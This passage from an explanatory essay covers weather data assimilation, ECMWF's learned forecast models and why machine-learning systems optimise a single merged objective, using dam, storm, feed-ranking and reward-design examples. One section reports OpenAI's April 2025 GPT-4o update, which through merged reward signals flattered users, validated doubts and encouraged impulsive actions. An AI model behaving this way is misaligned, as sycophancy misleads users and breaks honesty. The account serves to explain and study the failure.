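The Kalman filter calculates the 22.4 °C estimate with a direct formula. It computes a weight called the gain, *B* / (*B* + *R*) = 0.8, and moves the forecast toward the observation by that fraction of the distance between them, giving 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 °C. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The filter then carries both the estimate and its variance forward to the next observation. Errors in weather forecasts roughly double each day (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026, *HealDA*). Doubling an error multiplies its variance by four, so a variance of 0.8 grows to 3.2 after a day. The filter also adds a variance for the model's mistakes. If that is 0.8, the next forecast again has a variance of 4, and the cycle repeats.

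The Kalman filter keeps a covariance matrix as well as a point estimate, and it is exact if the model is linear and all errors are Gaussian. But for a billion variables, the matrix would have 10<sup>18</sup> entries, so weather services can't use the filter in this form.

Many of them use four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, which looks for the path through a time window that best fits all the observations in it. The common version treats the model as perfect, so the state at the start of the window determines everything that follows. The computer starts with an estimate of that state, runs the model forward and compares the results with the observations. It then uses a companion program, the adjoint model, to work out how to change the starting state to reduce the mismatch, and repeats the process until the improvement is small. This takes a lot of computing. Gupta and colleagues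 cite figures from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that put data assimilation at about 40 per cent of the computing in its operational system.

On its own, 4D-Var returns a single most probable path, with no measure of how wrong it might be. ECMWF therefore runs an ensemble of data assimilations and uses the differences between them to represent uncertainty about the starting state.

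The ensemble Kalman filter replaces the huge covariance matrix with a collection of model runs. Each run is one possible state of the atmosphere, and the spread among the runs estimates the forecast variance. Carrassi and colleagues report that about 100 runs are enough in many applications. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

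A particle filter also uses many model runs, called particles, but it corrects their weights instead of their positions. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observations if that particle were the true state. This follows Bayes' rule without assuming a bell curve, but with millions of observations, one particle soon holds nearly all the weight unless the number of particles is impossibly large.

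| Method | What it keeps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 4D-Var, common version | One most probable path | A perfect model and usually Gaussian errors |
| Kalman filter | A mean and covariances | A linear model and Gaussian errors |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | A sample of states | A correction that uses only means and covariances |
| Particle filter | A weighted sample of states | Enough particles to cover the likely states |

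### A storm with two possible tracks

The difference between these methods matters most when the distribution has more than one peak. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass 100 km north or 100 km south of a town. The average track runs through the town, even though the storm will miss it. A forecaster who acted on the average would evacuate the town and tell the villages on the two possible tracks that they were safe.

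The average is still the best single answer for minimising expected squared error. It is always wrong by 100 km, so its expected squared error is 10,000 km². Predicting the northern track is right half the time and wrong by 200 km the other half, so its expected squared error is 20,000 km². A bell curve with the correct mean and variance is no better as a description, because it peaks over the town, 100 km from either track.

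A method that finds the most probable track would avoid the town but would have to choose north or south. *Implicit particle methods and their connection with variational data assimilation* (2012) explains that when observations are sparse, the distribution often has several peaks and the 4D-Var cost function has several minima. A downhill search from a first guess may then stop at the nearest minimum. The paper proposes using existing 4D-Var programs to place particles in probable regions, which gives a weighted sample and an approximation to the mean.

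An ensemble can represent both tracks, with half its members 100 km north of the town and half 100 km south, but the ensemble Kalman filter can move members off those tracks when it assimilates the next observation. Suppose that observation puts the storm 60 km north of the town, with an error variance of 2,500 km². The ensemble has a variance of 10,000 km², so the gain is 0.8. Ignoring the random noise that the standard method adds to the observations, the northern members move to 68 km north of the town. The southern members move to 28 km north, onto a track that was never possible. A particle filter would leave both groups where they were and give the northern one about 99 per cent of the weight.

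### Where the comparison with decisions holds

Data assimilation estimates the state of the world, such as a storm's position. It doesn't decide whether to evacuate anyone, and somebody else still has to say how good or bad each outcome would be. Like the dam operator's calculation, it usually minimises one function and relies on one model of the errors.

A particle filter fits only half of Parson and colleagues' description. It relies on a single distribution for the errors, but it updates weights by Bayes' rule rather than minimising a cost function.

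The variational cost function also resembles a weighted sum of two objectives, but its weights describe accuracy rather than preferences. In the dam example, the weights express how much the town cares about water supply and flood safety, so one town may give flood safety twice the weight its neighbour does because it has made a different value judgement. In the temperature example, the weights express how accurate the forecast and the thermometer are, so they can be wrong, as when a forecaster takes a variance of 4 to be 1.

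The service makes a value judgment when it reduces the distribution to one estimate. We can treat each possible estimate as an option and assign a penalty to its error. If the penalty is the squared error, the best estimate is the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If every error has the same penalty regardless of size, the best estimate is close to the most probable state. Neither penalty is likely to match the town's priorities, since failing to warn people of a storm is much worse than a false alarm.

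The dam operator has the same problem. Suppose a hydrologist thinks a dry year has a probability of 0.6 but reports only that a dry year is most likely. An operator who plans for a dry year keeps the reservoir full, for a score of 90. If the hydrologist instead reports the probability, and the operator's utility is the logarithm of the score, the best choice is to keep the reservoir half full. The operator needs the distribution because the hydrologist can't know which single estimate would lead to the right choice.

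### When the model itself may be wrong

Ensembles and particle filters restore the range of possible states, but all their members may share one faulty model. Weak-constraint 4D-Var partly addresses this by adding a third term to the cost function. The path may then depart from the model's prediction at each step, with a penalty that depends on an assumed variance for the model's errors. This requires the computer to estimate the whole path, not only its start. Carrassi and colleagues note that the model-error covariances are hard to estimate reliably, and that weather services had only recently begun to use the method.

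The usual version of this term assumes the model's errors are random and average to zero, so it suits a model that is sometimes too wet and sometimes too dry, but not one that always predicts too little mountain snow.

A multi-model forecast uses several models built by different groups. The forecaster can weight the models and pool their results into a single distribution, usually broader than one model's. If the forecaster keeps the results separate, the operator receives several distributions and needs a rule for acting on more than one. Agreement between the models can mislead, because groups borrow methods from one another and may make the same mistakes.

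Hydrologists face a related choice when they calibrate a model of a river basin. The model has parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as how quickly the soil drains across a whole valley. Traditionally, hydrologists pick the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between simulated and recorded river flow. A 10 per cent error in a flood of 500 cubic metres per second adds 2,500 to this sum, while the same percentage error in a dry-weather flow of 5 cubic metres per second adds only 0.25. The calibration therefore fits the floods almost exclusively, although a dam operator also needs to know how much water arrives in a drought.

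The hydrologists Hoshin Gupta, Soroosh Sorooshian and Patrice Yapo argued in *Toward Improved Calibration of Hydrologic Models* (1998) that calibration is inherently a multi-objective problem. An imperfect model usually has no parameter values that give the best fit to floods, low flows and total volume at once. They proposed keeping the measures of fit separate and searching for the Pareto-optimal sets of parameter values. The result also tests the model, because if the values that reproduce floods well always reproduce low flows badly, the model probably leaves out or misrepresents something about the basin.

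The hydrologist Keith Beven pointed out a different problem, which arises even with one measure of fit. Many sets of parameter values, often very different from each other, match the river's record about equally well, which Beven called equifinality. In 1992 he and Andrew Binley proposed running a model with a large number of randomly chosen parameter sets, rejecting those that fit badly and using all the others to make predictions. Two sets that give similar results for the past thirty years may give different results for a flood larger than any on record, so choosing the one with the slightly better fit would hide a real uncertainty. Critics object that the analyst chooses the cut-off for rejecting sets and the weights given to the rest, so the resulting ranges are not probabilities in the ordinary sense.

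### How the training score changes a learned forecast

Since 2025, ECMWF has run two versions of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which learns from past data, alongside its physics-based weather model. The two versions were trained to minimise different quantities. AIFS Single, which began operating on 25 February 2025, was trained to minimise mean squared error, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes. AIFS ENS, which began operating on 1 July 2025, produces an ensemble and was trained to minimise a probabilistic score.

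Training on squared error favours the average track in the storm example. A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it predicted a storm that didn't come and once where it missed the real one. A forecast of a weak, smeared-out storm is penalised less. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) found that the squared-error model lost small-scale detail as its forecasts ran further ahead. The effect can extend to very large weather patterns. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), a version trained on forecasts up to 72 hours ahead damped variability too much even in patterns with wavelengths of about 2,000 km and more, and the researchers shortened the training forecasts.

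Smoothing also harms ensembles, because members that all drift towards the average differ too little. The forecast probabilities then no longer match how often events happen, as Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

AIFS ENS uses a score based on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of *M* members *x*<sub>*j*</sub> and an observation *y*, the CRPS is

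(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *y*| − (1/2*M*²) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*<sub>*k*</sub>|.

The first part is the average distance from the members to the actual outcome. The second part subtracts half the average distance between members, so that the score does not penalise spread in itself. Lower scores are better.

In the storm example, if an ensemble has one member on each track, its members are on average 100 km from the real storm. Subtracting 50 km for their spread gives a score of 50. Two members over the town score 100. Two members on the northern track score 0 or 200, which also averages 100. The CRPS is therefore lowest, and so best, for the ensemble that keeps both tracks, whereas the squared error of the ensemble's average is the same for that ensemble as for two storms over the town.

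During training, each ensemble member receives different random noise, and the model learns to turn this noise into realistic differences between forecasts. Lang and colleagues used only two or four members at a time, so they had to correct the score for ensemble size. With the standard correction, if all members but one match the observation exactly, the last can take any value without changing the score. They therefore mixed 95 per cent of the corrected score with 5 per cent of the ordinary one.

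The forecasts kept realistic detail throughout. From February to September 2024, they scored 5 to 20 per cent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables in the part of the atmosphere where most weather occurs. Lang and Magnusson report gains of up to 25 per cent for the operational version. They also found that its ensembles spread too widely for several variables, probably because it starts from disturbances designed for the less accurate physics model. During Storm Hans in April 2025, when up to 446 mm of rain fell in the Alps in 24 hours, both systems gave early signs of an extreme event but underpredicted the rain. AIFS ENS underpredicted it more, which may be because its grid is coarser, at about 30 km against 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.

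Comparing the two AIFS models tells us more about the training score than comparing either with a physics model, because a lead over physics also reflects differences in design and data. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that both AIFS models typically have errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than their physics-based counterparts. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but makes them too weak. So squared-error training can produce forecasts that are very accurate by the usual measures but still a poor guide to sharp events. ECMWF upgraded both models on 12 May 2026, and its model card, *aifs ens 2.0*, lists a 51-member forecast four times a day.

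Training still minimises a single number, the CRPS. A single objective can reward a model for representing several futures if it scores the whole distribution. But AIFS also has to combine errors from many variables and heights, which it does with a weighted sum. Lang and colleagues weighted each level by its air pressure, so a level high in the atmosphere at 100 hectopascals counted less than an eighth as much as one at 850 hectopascals. The model did worse than the physics-based ensemble at these high levels, especially in the version with no minimum weight, and Lang and colleagues believe the weighting caused this.

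### Learned assimilation

Most learned weather models still need a conventional analysis to start from, so they inherit its delays and errors. Gupta and colleagues at NVIDIA and two American research and weather organisations trained HealDA to replace this step. It takes in about ten million measurements from a 24-hour window and produces a global analysis in under a second on one graphics processor. ECMWF's ensemble of assimilations takes about an hour on some 1,800 computer nodes.

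HealDA was trained to reproduce ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, under one regression objective, so it has no cost function to minimise when it runs. It outputs a single best guess without a variance, though a probabilistic forecast model can then produce an ensemble from that guess.

HealDA's analyses are faster to produce but less accurate. For a standard measure of pressure patterns about 5 km up, they differed from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², against about 25 for ECMWF's operational analyses. If errors double daily, starting with twice the error should shorten a forecast's useful range by about a day, and forecasts started from HealDA did lose just under a day. This is a large gap, since Gupta and colleagues equate a day's improvement with a decade of traditional model development. However, the comparison may make ECMWF's analyses look more accurate than they are, because they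 share data and components with ERA5.

Claims that learned assimilation has caught up also need care because a system's apparent skill depends on the reference data. Gupta and colleagues show that the choice of reference can shift it by 12 to 24 hours. If each system is scored against its own analysis, the one with the blurrier analysis gains an advantage, because blurry fields are easier to predict. Gupta and colleagues also criticise systems that look best only at long range, where squared-error training has smoothed their forecasts.

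ECMWF is also testing a model called GraphDOP, which predicts future observations from past ones without producing a conventional analysis. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues tested it for June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Its error for air temperature near the ground started at 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the physics model at the same resolution, and stayed lower until day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the physics model did better. GraphDOP made larger errors in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of observations of conditions such as snow. Its training minimizes a weighted squared error, so its designers must still decide how much weight to give a satellite reading relative to a thermometer reading.

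## Why do machine-learning systems train on a single number?

Weather models that learn from data improve by reducing one number, even when it combines errors in many variables. Neural networks that translate text, rank posts or answer questions learn the same way. The number is usually a loss, an objective function that measures error, so lower is better. Some of the reasons for training on a single number come from the training algorithm, and others from the organisations that use it.

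### Gradient descent needs one direction

A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. For each parameter, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step makes a single change to the parameters, so it can follow only one direction.

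Suppose a learned controller for the dam has two parameters, the target water level and the delay between a storm warning and opening the gates. Its designers want to reduce two losses, one for water shortages and one for flood damage. Near the current settings, small changes have these effects:

| Change | Shortage loss | Flood loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the target level by one unit | −1 | +2 |
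| Lengthen the delay by one unit | 0 | +1 |

The gradient of the shortage loss is (−1, 0), so the controller can reduce that loss by raising the water level. The gradient of the flood loss is (2, 1), so the controller can reduce that loss by lowering the level and shortening the delay. The two losses alone don't determine whether to raise or lower the level. If the designers add the losses, the gradient of the sum is (1, 1), and gradient descent lowers both the level and the delay. Lowering each by one unit cuts the flood loss by 3 and raises the shortage loss by 1, which counts as progress because the total falls by 2.

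The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, looks for a step that reduces every loss. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.7 on the shortage gradient and 0.3 on the flood gradient, which gives (−0.1, 0.3). The algorithm moves in the opposite direction, raising the level by 0.1 and shortening the delay by 0.3. The shortage loss falls by 0.1. The flood loss rises by 0.2 because of the higher level and falls by 0.3 because of the shorter delay, for a net fall of 0.1. Such a step always reduces every loss unless the shortest average is zero. If some loss did not fall, giving its gradient a little more weight would produce a shorter average, which is impossible because the algorithm already uses the shortest.

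Training that protects both losses reduces their sum less than half as fast as training on the sum itself, for steps of equal length.

Once the delay reaches zero, the controller can adjust only the water level. Raising it makes floods worse and lowering it makes shortages worse, so MGDA stops. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, which means that no small step improves every loss. The reservoir may therefore end up high or low depending on where it started, whatever the town would prefer. A controller that minimizes a weighted sum keeps adjusting the level until the weighted effects on floods and shortages balance. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that MGDA can stop at every point where the plain sum would stop, and at others too.

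Even MGDA reduces the gradients to one weighted average at each step. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library with 21 algorithms for training on several ranking tasks, describes this as the typical update. The methods differ mainly in whether a designer fixes the weights in advance or a formula recalculates them during training. PCGrad, for example, removes from each gradient the part that opposes another gradient, then adds up what is left. For the dam, PCGrad would raise the level by 0.2 and shorten the delay by 1.4, cutting the shortage loss by 0.2 and the flood loss by 1.

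Calculating a separate gradient for each loss also takes more time and memory. After a network makes its predictions, the computer works backwards through it to find the gradient. A sum of losses needs only one backward pass, however many losses it contains, whereas separate gradients generally need one pass and one stored gradient for each loss. On a set of face photographs with 40 labels to predict, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than a plain sum. Other algorithms save time by calculating separate gradients for only part of the network.

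### Choosing between trained models

Engineers usually train a network many times with different settings and save copies along the way. To keep the best copy, they need to rank them all. Dominance often doesn't produce a full ranking, because one copy can be better than another on one objective and worse on a different one.

Kurin and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, to label the objects in each picture and estimate how far away they were. The two tasks use different measures of success, which can't sensibly be averaged, so the researchers picked a separate saved copy of the network for each measure. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a carmaker that wants one network in its cars has to choose one copy.

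A single score also lets researchers rank methods, although the ranking may depend on how they weight the tasks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods, including MGDA and PCGrad, for a network that translated English into French and Chinese. With the same trained networks, MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French counted for 90 per cent of the score, but below it when the languages counted equally.

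### Do the special optimisers beat a weighted sum?

Multi-task learning means training one network on several tasks. Papers introducing methods such as MGDA and PCGrad usually reported that these methods beat a weighted sum of losses. In 2022, two groups tested these claims with more careful baselines.

Kurin and colleagues used a sum with every weight equal to one. They tested it on overlapping handwritten digits, the face photographs, Cityscapes and a set of simulated robot tasks. They also gave it standard protections against overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. No special method consistently beat the sum. On 50 robot tasks, one run with the sum took about 15 hours, while MGDA and PCGrad each took more than a week. Some comparisons used only three runs per method, so they could have missed small differences.

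They argue that the special methods help by stopping training early or adding randomness, both of which reduce overfitting. On the face photographs, training on the sum without any protections brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so the tasks were not competing much, and the network's main difficulty was with new photographs.

Xin and colleagues tuned the weights instead. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 networks with a weighted sum, using every combination of nine weightings and six learning rates (the size of each training step). For French and Chinese, the best of these networks formed a Pareto front, and the results of every special method fell on it. In most runs, the weights that the special methods calculated barely changed, so the methods behaved much like fixed weightings that nobody had chosen. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which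 had far fewer training examples, a weighted sum with a roughly 30–70 split did better than any special method on new text in both languages.

Enlarging the network was a better use of the extra computing than MGDA. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, ran slightly faster than the original network with MGDA and did better in both languages.

Poor tuning may explain much of the disagreement with earlier papers. Published error rates for MGDA on the face photographs ranged from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent. In Xin and colleagues' own test, the plain sum, MGDA and PCGrad all fell between 9.23 and 9.53 per cent. A researcher who tunes a new method more carefully than the old one can easily produce a gap larger than that 0.3-point difference.

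Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, reached a less favourable conclusion about weighted sums. They studied simple linear networks with one shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, and a weighted sum with any positive weights will lead to that solution. If the layer is narrower, improving one task can worsen another, and there may be balanced compromises that no weighted sum can reach. In an experiment on real data, specialized methods found balanced solutions that the weighted sum missed. These findings don't directly contradict the translation results, because Hu and colleagues' example of an unreachable compromise has three tasks, while each translation network had two.

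Later work supports tuned weights but not equal ones. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, compared shared networks with separate networks for each task. On a large driving dataset, the shared network's average performance was 1.14 per cent worse than that of separate networks with equal weights, 5.57 per cent worse with MGDA, and 0.44 per cent better with the best weights from a search. On a three-task version of Cityscapes, it was 10.62 per cent worse with equal weights and 1.42 per cent better with searched weights. The search had an advantage because it took the best of 20 trials, which required 20 times as much computation as one run.

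Good weightings tended to give the tasks gradients of similar size. Yang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the weights early in training to bring the gradients closer in size, then fixing the weights. This takes only one training run. Older specialised methods have a similar aim, but here the rest of training uses an ordinary weighted sum.

*LDC-MTL* (2025) argues that fixed weights can let one task dominate, and the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that equal weights can leave some tasks with poor results. But much of the newer research tries to improve the single score rather than do without one. *SIMS* (2026) uses a single score because separate gradients take so much memory and computing. It also describes a formula, the smooth Tchebycheff score, that can in theory reach compromises that a weighted sum can't. The experiments therefore give designers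 a good practical reason to train on one number, provided they have the resources to search for the weights.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. This is a claim about goals in general, which is stronger than saying that single rewards are convenient.

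David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise because they help an agent to earn reward. A squirrel that maximises its survival time, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with other squirrels. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them, as well as attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time. They also preferred a general solution to separate methods for special cases.

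Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, several of them specialists in multi-objective reinforcement learning, wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that one reward may be enough for learning and imitation, but deny that it is enough for intelligence in general. They note that a weighted sum misses some compromises, and they give the example of lexicographic goals, where one objective always comes first and the next only breaks ties.

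Suppose the town council ranks flood safety first and compares water supply only when safety is equal. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the single number 101 × safety + supply reproduces this ranking. No single number can reproduce it if the scores can also take any value in between. Even with whole numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a safety point lowers the expected total by only 0.101, so one extra point of supply outweighs it. A council that puts safety first would refuse that trade, so its preferences violate continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

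Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help when goals change. If the council doubles the importance of flood safety after a bad winter, a controller trained on a merged reward may have to learn again, whereas one that has learned how its actions affect each objective can recalculate. This is a strong argument for keeping the information about each objective, but it doesn't show that the controller needs more than one number when it acts.

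The biological evidence is less decisive. Animals have separate systems for pain, hunger, thirst and social contact. Vamplew and colleagues argue that no single signal could combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. However, a reward can depend on the animal's condition, so that food becomes more valuable as hunger grows. An animal with separate systems for these needs could still compare them on a common scale when it chooses what to do.

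Both sides claim to have the more general theory. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry. But a system with a longer list still needs a rule for choosing between actions when the entries conflict, and Silver and colleagues would presumably reply that this rule could have supplied the single reward in the first place.

Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out when the hypothesis holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They start with preferences between possible histories of what an agent does and observes, including gambles between histories. A reward can represent these preferences exactly when they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition about time. If *t* is a first step and *h* is the history that follows it, the utilities then obey

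*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first step, and the factor *γ*(*t*) determines how much the rest of the history counts. Adding the same first step to any two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by *γ*(*t*). In the most common version of reinforcement learning, *γ*(*t*) is a constant slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

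A council that would forgive one flood but not two could break this condition. After a flood this year, the difference between futures with and without another flood becomes much larger, while the difference between a dry future and a normal one stays the same. No single factor can produce both results. The designer can often fix this by including past floods in the controller's description of the current situation, so that the reward for a second flood can differ from that for a first.

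The reward hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals. Anyone who rejects one of the axioms, such as completeness, has a reason to reject the hypothesis too. But a designer may still use a single reward to approximate a goal that doesn't meet the conditions.

### A feed as a weighted sum

Social media companies face this problem in practice when they decide which posts to show first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights in its main ranking formula. A neural network predicted the probability that a user would respond to a post in each of ten ways. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results.

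| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watch at least half of the video | 0.005 |
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply and get a response from the author | 75 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 |
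| Report the post | −369 |

Suppose a holiday photograph has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175. A provocative political post has a 2 per cent chance of a like, a 3 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.05 per cent chance of a report. Its score is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 − 0.0005 × 369 = 0.2305, so it appears first. The photograph would appear first only if the chance of a report on the political post were above about 1 in 1,240.

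The weights don't directly show how much the company valued each response, because some responses are much rarer than others. Twitter said it first set the weights so that each response contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them to improve platform metrics. None of the responses measures whether a post is true or whether the user was glad to have read it, except through their effect on what people click.

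X published code for a newer system in January 2026. It uses a larger network to predict a longer list of responses, such as sharing a post or following its author, but still adds up their weighted probabilities. The release left out the values of the weights, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each response counted. In both versions, separate rules filter out some posts and limit how often the same author appears. These rules work like the hard limit on the dam's water level.

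### Merged rewards in language models

A language model first learns to predict text by minimizing a single loss. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers and receives a reward for each. Some rewards come from simple checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Others come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people or other judges would prefer.

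In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described this process in unusual detail for its R1 model. An early version, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek added the two with equal weight. The model learned to solve difficult problems but often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, combined rewards for correct results and consistent language with a penalty for length.

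DeepSeek's training method has the model write a group of answers to the same question. The method then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Adding the rewards before this calculation can hide what an answer did well. Suppose two answers in one group earn total rewards of 0 and 1, because the second has the right format but the wrong result. In another group, the totals are 0 and 2, because the second answer gets both right. The calculation turns both pairs of totals into −1 and +1, so the model gets no stronger push towards the better answer. *GDPO* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA, proposes scaling each reward separately before adding them. The second group then becomes −2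 and +2, while the first stays at −1 and +1. A further scaling step across many groups keeps the numbers in a steady range, and each answer still ends up with a single number.

Developers can multiply rewards instead of adding them. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI described a training method that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0, whereas a sum would give it 0.9. A cautious answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, more than a flat refusal that is just as safe but scores 0.1 for helpfulness. This is the multiplicative utility function for the dam with both constants set to zero.

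### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, shows how adding one reward can weaken another. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

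In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

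As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone. If user feedback gets a weight *w* and the main signal gets 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Adding user feedback can therefore reward flattery even if nobody intends it to and the main signal stays the same.

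OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for flattery, and the company decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the numbers looked good. That promise adds a human veto after training but doesn't change the merged reward.

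This explanation comes only from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company did not publish the weights or a version trained without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the thumbs signal may have been only one of several causes.

### Whose number is it?

An operator's interests also affect what a system maximises. Maximilian Kasy's *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) gives the example of hiring software. Suppose *Y* is how much a worker would contribute to a firm's profits, *c* is the worker's wage, and *h*(*X*) is 1 if the firm hires an applicant with characteristics *X* and 0 otherwise. The software maximises the average of *h*(*X*) × (*Y* − *c*), so the firm hires everyone whose predicted contribution exceeds their wage, regardless of what the job would mean to the applicants.

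Kasy argues that private companies mainly maximise profit, so appeals to their engineers' ethics can change little unless regulation, strikes or public pressure change what is profitable. He concludes that the people affected should have democratic control over the objectives and the data and computers needed to pursue them. Lempert (2019), in *Bezos World Or Levelers*, also blames firms' incentives, because firms want customers to choose what is good for the company. He adds that researchers have their own motives, since scientists look for objective truth and engineers for technical brilliance, and both tend to favour algorithms that work without human judgement.

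The profit motive explains the content of many objectives much better than it explains why each system has only one. Twitter tuned its weights to platform metrics, and OpenAI collected a signal about what its users liked. But if profit were the main reason for using a single objective, public bodies and scientists should do so less often. Yet ECMWF, which European governments fund, trains its weather models on a single score. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026), which draws on fifteen years of work with governments, describes public agencies where the algorithm minimises one loss while the staff around it balance limited resources and several values. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics, with roots in ideas about rational choice that are centuries older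 than software companies.

Institutions may still matter by deciding how much of a choice to hand over to the machine. Lempert's counterexample is decision support, where algorithms help groups with conflicting interests discuss problems such as adapting a town to climate change. Researchers in this field took algorithms built to run without people and adapted them to show results for several objectives and possible futures. They did so because their clients needed to agree on an action without first agreeing on a forecast or a goal.

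A town council can spend an evening discussing three policies for a dam, but nobody can discuss each of the half a million steps that Xin and colleagues used to train one translation network, so the training procedure has to settle the trade-off automatically. The operator can still decide whether to train one network or several with different weights on the objectives, and whether the people affected see the alternatives before one goes into use.

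## What is lost when several goals are added into one score?

A controller that adds its objectives together trades them off against each other at a fixed rate. If the dam's controller gives water supply a weight of *w* and flood safety a weight of 1 − *w*, a point of supply is worth *w* / (1 − *w*) points of safety, whether the town is short of water or has plenty. The operator can change the weights, but some sensible policies don't get the highest score with any choice of weights.

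### Why the compromise never wins

We can read the columns of the dam table as two objectives in the same year. The weighted sums are then the same as the expected utilities of the raw scores, with *w* in place of the probability of a dry year: 20 + 70*w* for "keep full", 90 − 70*w* for "keep low" and 50 for "keep half full". As before, "keep half full" never has the highest sum. But it is Pareto-optimal, and a council that fears both droughts and floods might well choose it.

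A small change in the weight can also reverse the controller's policy. At *w* = 0.49 it keeps the reservoir low, and at *w* = 0.51 it keeps it full. An engineer who thinks the town is too exposed to floods can lower the weight on supply gradually, but the controller will switch straight from full to low, skipping the compromise.

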